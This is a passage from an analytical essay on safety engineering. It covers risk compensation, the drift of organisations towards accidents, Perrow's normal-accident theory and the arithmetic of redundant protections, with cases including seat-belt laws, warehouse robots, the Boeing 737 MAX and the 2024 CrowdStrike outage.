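Leveson herself rejects much of the arithmetic behind the forecast. In her account, analysts can study parts separately and then combine the results only if each part operates independently and behaves the same way alone as it does within the whole. There must also be no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and analysts must be able to examine interactions two at a time. Safety usually doesn't meet these conditions, unlike an aircraft's weight, which an engineer can find by adding up the weights of the parts.

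Leveson distinguishes systems theory, on which she bases her own methods, from complexity theory, on which Dekker and colleagues rely. Both deal with properties that emerge from interactions. In her view, complexity theory suits natural systems such as the weather, whose parts rearrange themselves in ways that scientists do not fully understand. Systems theory suits things that people have designed, such as aircraft and most organisations, which do not rearrange themselves spontaneously. Because engineers know the design and control the changes to it, she argues, they can usually predict even emergent properties such as safety.

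Leveson's distinction works best for machinery such as the Mars Polar Lander, since people designed both its legs and its software. It is less convincing for drivers and mechanics, because nobody designed the way a frightened driver steers. An airline's maintenance programme is formally a designed system, but the greasing interval that contributed to the Alaska Airlines crash grew over three decades without anyone choosing the total increase in risk. Leveson accepts that complexity theory may suit some social systems that nobody designed, such as communities. Drivers on a public road are more like a community than an aircraft.

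Leveson's methods aim to predict what could go wrong, not how often it will. She wants engineers to rely less on probabilistic methods, which she considers inaccurate for complex systems, and to give designers qualitative information about hazards instead. An analyst using her approach might foresee that a sudden stop could throw a load off a forklift, and the company could then redesign the truck to make it safer, but the analyst could not promise 180 fewer injuries. Her approach therefore does not support the predictability assumption, which is about the amount of harm avoided.

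### What large numbers make predictable

Dekker's and Leveson's doubts about prediction seem to leave little room for quantified risk assessment, in which analysts use failure rates and probabilities to estimate how often losses will occur. Its best defence is that large populations can follow regular patterns even when nobody understands the individual cases. In Weaver's example, millions of balls roll about at random on a billiard table. Nobody can follow any one of them, but a physicist can calculate how many will hit a stretch of the rail each second. Similarly, a life insurance company doesn't know when a particular customer will die, but it can reliably predict how many will die in a year.

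Large injury counts are more predictable because chance variations cancel out. If injuries are independent, a count of ten has a standard deviation of about 3, or 32% of the total. A count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32, or 3%. A national regulator can therefore forecast next year's injuries much more reliably than a single warehouse can.

Variations no longer cancel out when something affects everyone at once. Weaver notes that the statistical method fails if someone lines the balls up and sets them all rolling in parallel. Suppose the Christmas rush or a new delivery target typically moves injuries in every warehouse up or down together by 20%. The standard deviation of a count of 1,000 is then √(1,000 + 200²), or about 202, instead of 32. Adding more warehouses hardly helps, because the shared 20% remains. Weaver thought such problems, which he called "organized complexity",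 needed more than the mathematics of averages. His examples include the behaviour of a labour union or a group of manufacturers.

A regular total of deaths or crashes is not enough to predict how a new device will change it. An insurer that knows how many customers will die under present conditions cannot work out from this how many a new drug would save. That requires comparing people who take the drug with people who do not. This is why the large numbers of crashes on American roads did not make the early forecasts for antilock brakes accurate, although they later allowed analysts to measure the effect precisely. The early estimate for stability control in cars, which was based on crashes on real roads, proved much more accurate.

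Analysts have no such record for an unbuilt plant, so they have to work from its components. A common method is the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, with a probability for each. Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, accept that such models may not behave like the systems they represent. They nevertheless argue that declaring fault trees obsolete does not help, because a model realistic enough to reproduce a system's surprises becomes as hard to understand as the system itself. A faithful simulation will also normally not show a path to failure, since real systems normally do not fail.

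The human part of these models is especially weak. Ale and Slater recount that researchers in the 1960s found that human actions led to failures much less often than psychologists' error rates implied, which suggested that people were catching many errors before they did harm. An analyst who counts errors and assumes each one leads to harm will therefore overestimate the benefit of a device that prevents them. A better estimate would require knowing how many errors caused no harm, which organisations seldom record. Ale and Slater call this the denominator problem. On the railways, for example, analysts can work out what fraction of trains approaching a red signal stopped at it, but to estimate failures per journey they would also need the total number of journeys, which is difficult and expensive to obtain.

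Ale and Slater also dispute the claim, often made after an accident, that nobody could have known beforehand how it might happen. They write that almost every incident report they know of proves this false. In most cases, somebody had reported the danger and others had dismissed it. Flammable cladding helped spread the fire that killed 72 people in London's Grenfell Tower, and similar fires had occurred at Knowsley Heights in 1991 and Lakanal House in 2009. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that people knew about the risks behind disasters such as Challenger but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Dekker and colleagues, by contrast, think the outcome of decisions like the one about Columbia's foam was probably impossible to foresee.

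The Grenfell Tower fire is strong evidence that people can foresee a kind of disaster, because similar fires had already happened elsewhere. But incident reports are a poor guide to how well warnings predict disasters, because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. To find out how often such warnings come true, someone would also have to count the warnings that no disaster followed.

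## Do people and organisations take more risk once they are protected?

A driver wearing a seat belt can take a bend faster than before and still face the same chance of dying. If she does, she gives up some of the protection the belt provides. Researchers suspected this behaviour, called risk compensation, in drivers with antilock brakes. Two well-known theories try to explain it but differ on how much of the protection people will give up.

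The American economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers weigh the time they save by driving fast against the higher chance of injury or death. A seat belt reduces that danger, and people tend to do more of something when it becomes less dangerous. Drivers should therefore offset some of a safety device's benefit by driving faster, though the argument does not establish how much.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982, known as risk homeostasis. He proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The target depends on what they gain or lose by taking risks, such as the time they save by speeding or the insurance discount they earn by avoiding accidents. Better brakes don't change these incentives, so the theory predicts that drivers will take more risks until they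 are back at their target.

Suppose a device would cut deaths from 500 to 400 if nobody drove differently. Under Wilde's theory, deaths would return to 500. If they settle at 430, drivers have offset 30% of the benefit, which fits Peltzman's argument and contradicts Wilde's. If they stay at 400, there is no sign that drivers compensated.

Wilde's best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. The roads must have felt more dangerous, and motor insurance claims fell by 40%. Claims returned to normal over the next six weeks, and road deaths within about two years. Drivers evidently took more care for a while, though the authorities had also lowered speed limits for the changeover.

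Long-run trends are harder for Wilde to explain. American road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s, when federal car regulation began, and 2012. One could explain this by assuming that Americans' target level of risk also fell, but unless somebody measures the target separately, a similar assumption would make the theory fit any result.

### Peltzman's estimates

Peltzman tested his argument on equipment that American regulators made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, windscreens that resist penetration, and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. Peltzman modelled road deaths from the years before regulation, projected the model forward, and found that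 actual deaths roughly matched the projection.

Sam Peltzman's most confident finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His national figures suggested that fewer car occupants had died but more pedestrians had. His theory required riskier driving to cancel only part of the safety benefit, but his data seemed to show that it cancelled all of it.

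A result like this depends on the accuracy of the projection. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, while Peltzman relied on trends in published totals. Critics who reanalysed Peltzman's data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for years before regulation.

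Other economists mostly found smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but far less than the benefit of the devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most such tests found some offset but used aggregate data. National totals depend on fuel prices, drinking laws and the age of the population as well as on safety equipment, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

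### What seat belt laws did

Seat belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use and deaths across the states from 1983 to 1997.

Cohen and Einav tested whether seat belts make drivers careless by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts can affect these people only by changing how drivers behave, so if belts make drivers careless, more people in these groups should die. But people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison could make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore used the timing of seat belt laws to isolate the increase in belt use that the laws caused. With this correction,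 belts clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no significant effect on deaths among the other groups.

They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so careless driving would have to increase those deaths by 30 to 60% to cancel the gain. An increase that large would be hard to miss, though a small one could go unnoticed. The estimate is a net figure, so it already includes any occupants who died because belted drivers became careless.

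The estimated benefit was only between a quarter and a half of the 5,536 lives the government had forecast would be saved, even though there was little sign that drivers compensated by taking more risk. One possible reason is that the people who obey a new belt law are the more cautious of those who had gone without. They have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them, while the worst drivers still don't wear belts.

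The main result held when Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, using data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver only for not wearing a belt reduced occupants' deaths by 5 to 9%. Most of their tests showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but a few did. When they gave populous states more weight, for example, three of four versions linked a change from a weaker law to a stronger one with more of these deaths. Some compensation is therefore possible, but a full offset does not fit these data.

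Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after a law raised seat-belt use from 16% to 77%, and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. They measured speed, following distance, turns in front of oncoming traffic and stopping at amber lights. Newfoundland's drivers changed no more than Nova Scotia's, except that they drove more slowly on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. But Janssen (1994) had habitual non-wearers wear belts and found that they drove faster.

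### Who has reason to compensate?

To help explain such mixed results, the road safety researcher James Hedlund argued in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to behave differently, and they are free to do so.

A steering column that absorbs the force of a crash does not meet the first condition, because drivers seldom think about it. This makes it hard to believe that drivers offset the whole benefit of the 1960s equipment. Antilock brakes did not meet the condition either for the many owners who did not know their cars had them. The Munich taxi drivers, however, knew about theirs.

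Racing drivers meet all four conditions. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973, a period when the cars became safer. It estimates that drivers responded by driving more recklessly, so the safety changes had no effect, on average, on the number of driver casualties. But racing teams pay drivers to go as fast as they dare, so this is weak evidence about commuters.

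Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three gave mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory. Support was limited even though cyclists can easily notice a helmet and are free to ride faster in one. However, many of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not. Cautious people may both wear helmets and ride carefully, which would hide some compensation.

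One experiment avoided this problem by having the same people ride with and without a helmet. People who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while those who didn't rode at the same speed either way. The regular wearers may have been reacting to the loss of familiar protection. If so, giving helmets to people who have never worn one would not lead them to take more risk.

Other people may respond to the protection instead. The psychologist Ian Walker measured how closely cars overtook him on his bicycle and found that they passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Drivers still left more than a metre on average, and Jake Olivier, who reanalysed the data, argued that the difference did not matter for safety.

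### How an organisation uses up its safety margin

A driver who speeds takes some of the risk herself, but a manager in a company can speed up the work while somebody else gets hurt. Seeing that the new equipment allows more output is enough reason for him to do so, even if he doesn't enjoy risk or feel safer.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). His model treats each way of running an operation as a point inside three boundaries. If the operation crosses the first, its costs bankrupt it; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. The safety margin is the distance between the way people normally work and the third boundary.

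The model then works in four steps:

1. Competition makes managers look for cheaper methods, which moves work away from bankruptcy.
2. Staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overwork.
3. Both pressures push work towards the boundary where accidents happen. People try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort, and no single change looks reckless.
4. The drift continues until something opposes it, such as an enforced rule, a safety campaign or an accident.

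The greasing interval on the Alaska Airlines jets lengthened in much this way. A new safety device moves the accident boundary further away but doesn't reduce either pressure. Suppose forklift trucks in a warehouse start hitting people when they go faster than 12 kilometres an hour, and drivers normally do 9, which leaves a margin of 3. A sensor that stops the truck in time raises the limit to 15 and the margin to 6. If delivery targets then push the normal speed up to 12, the company moves more goods, but the margin is back to 3 and the workers are no safer than they were before the sensor.

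Unlike Wilde's drivers, people in this model aren't aiming for a particular level of risk, so the drift need not stop when risk returns to its original level. It might stop sooner because the trucks can't go any faster, or continue further because people overestimate the sensor. The model predicts the direction of the drift but not its size, which makes it easy to apply after an accident and hard to refute. Testing it requires evidence that the device caused the change in work, since output might have grown anyway and an apparent rise in injuries might come from better records.

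### The miners' safety lamp

Methane seeps out of coal and explodes when it meets a naked flame. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in fine wire gauze, which cools burning gas so that the fire does not spread outside. The lamp let miners work in places where a candle might have caused a fatal explosion.

A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 on deaths in the mines of Northumberland and Durham. It counted 447 in the 18 years before the safety lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee attributed the increase to much higher coal production and to owners using the lamp to open seams they had previously avoided as too gassy. Rasmussen's model would predict the opening of these seams.

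Deaths rose by 20%. Output probably rose by more, in which case fewer people died per ton of coal. But some of the extra coal came from seams that would have stayed closed without the lamp, and the committee's totals do not separate this coal from coal mined to meet ordinary growth in demand.

The totals are also weak evidence of any increase in danger. One explosion, at Felling in 1812, killed 92 people, about as many as the entire difference between the two periods. Fuller records could also explain part of the rise, since Britain had no mines inspectorate until 1850. The lamp itself was flawed, because a strong draught could drive the flame through the gauze. The move into gassier seams is good evidence that mine owners used up some of their new safety margin, but the death counts do not show that they used up all of it.

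### Radar in fog

Radar lets a ship's officers detect other ships in fog, and many people expected it to end collisions. It also lets a captain keep to his timetable when he would once have slowed down. Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, reports 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. He thought the increase "quite likely attributable" to radar, because crews took greater risks than the equipment allowed, though he accepted that overconfidence might not be the only cause.

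Traffic growth could account for the whole increase. Saleh (1985), in *Investigation into marine collisions*, gives the world's trading fleet as 22,700 ships in 1960 and 30,600 in 1970, which works out at about 27% growth in eight years. A collision needs two ships, so in the same stretch of water the number of possible encounters grows with the square of the number of ships:

1.27² ≈ 1.61

If Channel traffic grew as fast as the world fleet, encounters rose by about 61%, slightly more than the 57% rise in collisions. This estimate is rough, because ships were also getting larger and faster, but it suggests that the risk per encounter stayed about the same. Radar may have brought no further benefit, or captains may have offset the benefit by going faster. But many ships already had radar in the first period, so the comparison cannot show the effect of introducing it.

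Better reporting explains another apparent increase. Saleh's worldwide count rose from 398 collisions in 1961–65 to 452 in 1966–70, but the later figure included 48 cases from an additional Japanese source. The count from Lloyd's reports rose only from 398 to 404.

Saleh gives eight reasons why radar did not reduce collisions more, including faster steaming in fog, misreading the radar and failing to keep a good lookout. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided although each had detected the other on radar. Saleh adds that schedules and better technology together gave crews more incentive to take risks. This fits Rasmussen's model, but Saleh does not report ships' speeds in fog before and after they had radar, so the extent of any compensation is unknown.

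### Warehouse robots

In many large warehouses, robots now carry goods to workers who used to walk miles a day to fetch them. The robots also relieve people of heavy lifting. Their main purpose is to raise output, but companies such as Amazon promote them as a safety measure too.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) links the robots to 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries are those that make people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but not time off.

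If a warehouse began with 100 injuries of each kind, these changes would leave it with 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, a total of 237 instead of 200. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many non-severe injuries one would accept to prevent a severe one. It also depends on whether injuries are measured per worker or per item handled. If workers handled twice as many goods, the warehouse would have about 40% fewer injuries per item, even though each worker got hurt more often.

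Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. According to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, a group of labour unions calculated that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate more than 54% higher than at its other sites. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes a similar finding by the news organisation Reveal but warns that it is only a correlation. Amazon objected to Reveal's use of the word "serious".

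Much of the disagreement may come from the word "serious". Amazon describes a standard injury measure that includes cases in which someone with a strain works with restricted duties. If the critics counted such cases as serious while Ravindran and colleagues counted them as non-severe, "serious" injuries could rise even as injuries that kept people off work fell. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Amazon also reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both lost-time injuries and all recordable injuries. Those are the company's own figures for a later year, and a simple comparison does not account for other differences between sites.

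According to TechHQ's *Are industrial robots safe alongside humans?*, Amazon has also argued that its numbers were high because it encouraged staff to report even minor incidents. That might explain why Amazon's rates exceed other companies', but if the policy applied at all its warehouses, it would not explain a gap between those with robots and those without. Better reporting would also not easily explain why the rise in minor injuries was especially sharp around Amazon's annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

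The pace of work fits this pattern better. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to faster work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University, staff at robotic sites found the work less exhausting but described managers' targets as up to two or three times as high.

Robots do not necessarily increase workload. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of another American retailer. Those at robotic sites had less control over their work than those who pulled carts by hand, but reported similar physical and mental demands. Workers whose robots kept them at a fixed station reported higher physical demands than those whose robots moved around the building with them. Kowalski measured job quality, not injuries, so his survey cannot show whether these workers were safer.

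The most direct test would be to keep the robots and reduce the pressure to work fast. Amazon did something close to this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed targets. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that an internal study found both policies lowered injury risks and recommended making them permanent, but company leaders refused, citing productivity. This account comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, and Amazon rejects its claim that faster work has meant more injuries. Because the pandemic also changed much else about warehouse work, the study is only suggestive evidence that the pressure for speed caused injuries.

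## How can added protection create new accidents?

Risk compensation depends on people changing what they do. A protection can also cause accidents when everyone behaves as before, because it is one more part that can break, confuse operators or interfere with other parts. One example is the piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor. The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory around such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

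### Perrow's argument

Perrow begins with interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. When a system has many such connections, several small failures can combine unexpectedly. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received its signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

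His next premise is about tight coupling, which means that parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a class can be put off for a week if the lecturer falls ill. Operators can't pause a reactor that is losing coolant while they work out what is wrong.

Perrow points out that safety devices are also parts of the system. Each new valve, sensor or backup brings new connections and new ways to fail, which adds to the complexity that causes accidents. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. He concludes that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that more protection will not eliminate them.

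Even if accidents are inevitable, as Perrow argues, a safety device can make them less frequent. A plant with a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year will almost certainly have one if it runs for long enough, but a device that cuts the chance to one in 20,000 is still worth having. To show that the device does no good, Perrow would have to show that it adds as much danger as it removes, and his premises do not establish that.

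Some safety measures add no complexity to a system, and some make it simpler. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with much of what Perrow wrote about backups, and they consider backups and protection systems among the least effective and most costly safety measures. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that each fits only the right socket.

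### The arithmetic of layers

Redundancy means having extra parts or people that can do a job if the first ones fail. Suppose a chemical tank has three protections against overflowing, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. That cause strikes one time in 100. Each protection also fails for reasons of its own nine times in 100, so the chance that all three fail is:

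0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

That is about one time in 93, nearly eleven times as often as the first calculation implied. Engineers call the failure of several protections at once for one shared reason a common-cause failure. A tenth is a common rule of thumb for the share of equipment failures that have such causes. The table gives the chance that every protection fails:

| Protections | If they fail independently | If a tenth of failures share a cause |
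|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

However many protections the owners add, all of them will still fail together at least one time in 100, because the power cut alone happens that often. The owners would do better to look for the shared cause. If they halved the number of power cuts, three protections would all fail together about one time in 171, even if each one failed as often as before.

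Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. The aviation industry once considered the failure of all four engines on one flight so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Nobody had thought of volcanic ash, which can stop every engine at once. A part that fails can also destroy others. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer.

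### Can extra guards make a nuclear site less secure?

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended this reasoning to people. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why the extra guards could backfire.

Adding components can increase the chance that a single failure defeats them all. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine. On each flight, every engine has one chance in 1,000 of stopping without damaging anything else, and one in a million of starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about three in a million, one from both engines stopping and two from fire. With four engines, it is about four in a million, almost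 all from fire. Adding guards to a guard force can increase risk in the same way, because any one of them could be working for terrorists.

Sagan's other two reasons concern behaviour. People do less when they think somebody else will act, and he gives examples of this even in elite military units. Managers who feel well protected may also take on more dangerous work, as mine owners did once they had the safety lamp.

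Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force to test these ideas. Only infiltrators, the model's example of a shared cause of failure, reduced security on their own. Shirking mostly made protection more expensive. In the model, when a force is 20% larger than normal, each guard is only 70% as effective, so the force is weaker than before (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), but doubling the normal number more than makes up for the shirking (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). Taking on more dangerous work did not make security collapse either, but it used up the spare protection and left the sites exposed to infiltrators. Security recovered when the simulated managers improved their supervision of guards as fast as they hired them. Ghaffarzadegan chose these figures because real data on security are hard to get, so the simulation shows only what follows from Sagan's ideas if the assumptions are about right.

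Bunn (2004) demonstrated in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that small changes in such assumptions can reverse the result. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. He finds this version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run those sites evidently don't consider six guards useless.

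A larger force can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected them to be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. A traitor who could be disastrous in a force of five might make little difference in a force of twenty, and a larger force has enough people to require guards to work in pairs. There was no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Bunn recommended measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage, though guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk.

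### Defences that hide their own decay

Rasmussen, who modelled how work drifts towards accidents, pointed out that layered defences have another weakness, because their deterioration is hard to notice. When one layer stops working, the others still prevent the accident, so the failure has no visible effect. A manager who cuts maintenance on that layer saves money and sees no harm, which makes it easier to cut maintenance on the next.

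If the tank with three independent protections comes close to overflowing ten times a year, it should overflow about once a century. If one protection fails and nobody repairs it, the tank should overflow about once a decade. Its owners would still have a 60% chance of going another five years without an overflow, and in that case the accident record would look as good as ever. They can find the failed protection only by testing each one separately.

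### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and her co-workers think that Perrow and many of his critics wrongly assume that accidents begin when a component fails. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Organisations can produce accidents in the same way. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people had decided on the design of the ship and the harbour, the handling of cargo and passengers, and the timetable. Each decision could be correct on its own terms, but nobody knew how it would interact with the rest. A backup for any one component does not help prevent this kind of accident.

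Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. They start from constraints, rules that the system must never break. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage cabinet is open, and aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, acts to enforce each constraint. Feedback shows the controller whether its actions are working.

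Every controller also needs a picture of the process it controls, and many accidents happen when that picture is wrong. The Mars lander's software registered a landing while the spacecraft was still falling. A health minister who receives no reports of contaminated water may conclude that the water is clean. When two controllers share a process, each may leave a necessary action to the other.

In this model a new safety device is another controller, so designers have to ask what the device's information about the process depends on and whether its actions could conflict with another controller's. These questions are useful before an accident, but the model is less informative afterwards because one can describe almost any accident as a failure to enforce some constraint.

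### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The model had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software that automatically lowered the nose by moving the tailplane. This was partly a safety function, since an aircraft whose nose is too high can stall (its wings lose lift).

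The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

A sensor had failed, but the software did what its designers had specified, using incorrect information about the flight. The pilots also had incomplete information. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing offered regulators the function's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version had important differences, and nobody had told pilots about them. Relying on the tanker's record also depended on the premise that tests resemble use, with years of service in another aircraft as the test.

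The crashes fit Perrow's view that a protective device can introduce a new danger, but they do not support his view that such accidents are inevitable. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to the function. The repair also used redundancy. The redesigned software compares two sensors and does not act when they disagree, which protects against either one failing.

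### The security update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its security software. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems repeatedly crashed and restarted.

Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing suspicious behaviour, so that it can detect new threats without a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch the company had introduced in February. The definition for one kind of file listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program supplied only 20.

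The mismatch did no harm at first because every early file had a wildcard in the 21st position, an entry that matches anything, so the program never needed the missing item. It also survived several layers of testing:

- CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st position.
- A stress test used a file designed to match any possible value.
- The first several files worked normally on customers' computers, because they contained the wildcard too.
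- A checking program, the Content Validator, approved the July file on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items.

The July file was the first to require a real comparison with the 21st item. That item did not exist, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read it. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when a computer starts, so restarting often caused another crash. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that file.

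Multiplying the failure rates of these checks would have greatly underestimated the chance that they would all fail. The first three could not detect the mismatch while the wildcard was there, so for this fault they gave no more protection than one check. The same fault could also have disabled a customer's main and backup machines at once, if the backups were Windows machines protected by the same software.

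CrowdStrike's own account fits Perrow's theory well. The company blames a "confluence" of problems, and the update spread too quickly for anyone to stop it after the first crashes. The remedies, however, were fairly ordinary. The company corrected the number of items, made the program check that an item exists before reading it, and began testing every position without wildcards. It also began releasing such files in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small group of computers before it reaches the rest. This extra layer of protection works by loosening the coupling between customers, but those in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

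The number of crashed computers does not show whether Falcon has done more harm than good. Judging that would also require an estimate of the attacks it has prevented, including any that could have spread as widely as the update did.

### Aircraft carriers and control towers

From the late 1980s, Perrow's best-known opponents, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work but seldom had accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their good records to technical skill, constant attention to small problems, a willingness to learn, and leaders who gave safety a high priority.

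These researchers saw redundancy as a strength. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the equipment that stops a plane as it lands, and a senior officer oversees them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

Leveson and her colleagues object that the researchers chose organisations for their good records. Such studies can't show that the practices led to those records, because organisations with poor records may have had the same practices.

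The organisations also had advantages that few companies share. They used stable, well-understood technology, and safety was their purpose or close to it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm, while an airline or a chemical plant loses money whenever it stops operating. The operations were also loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. These studies therefore may not refute Perrow, since his theory predicts few system accidents where coupling is loose.

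Whether it is safe to call off a landing depends on the surroundings. When a sailor on an aircraft carrier does so, the aircraft has somewhere safe to go because the air around the ship is usually almost empty. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need that option, but only a change to the runways or the traffic procedures can make it safe.

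Specifying what redundancy is meant to protect against resolves some of the disagreement about it. A second person checking the arresting gear is likely to catch a random slip by the first, but the check doesn't help if both follow the same faulty procedure.

### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

Perrow's classification of industries by complexity and coupling matches their accident records poorly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners seldom crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in the more than sixty years before Leveson and colleagues' paper. Mining, which he ranked fairly low on both counts, has historically been very dangerous.

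Perrow could reply that his theory concerns only what he called system accidents, in which failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. A mine may have many deaths from simple causes such as falling rock, and these would not count against the theory. But then a test of the theory would have to separate system accidents from other accidents, and investigators might easily disagree about what somebody should have anticipated.

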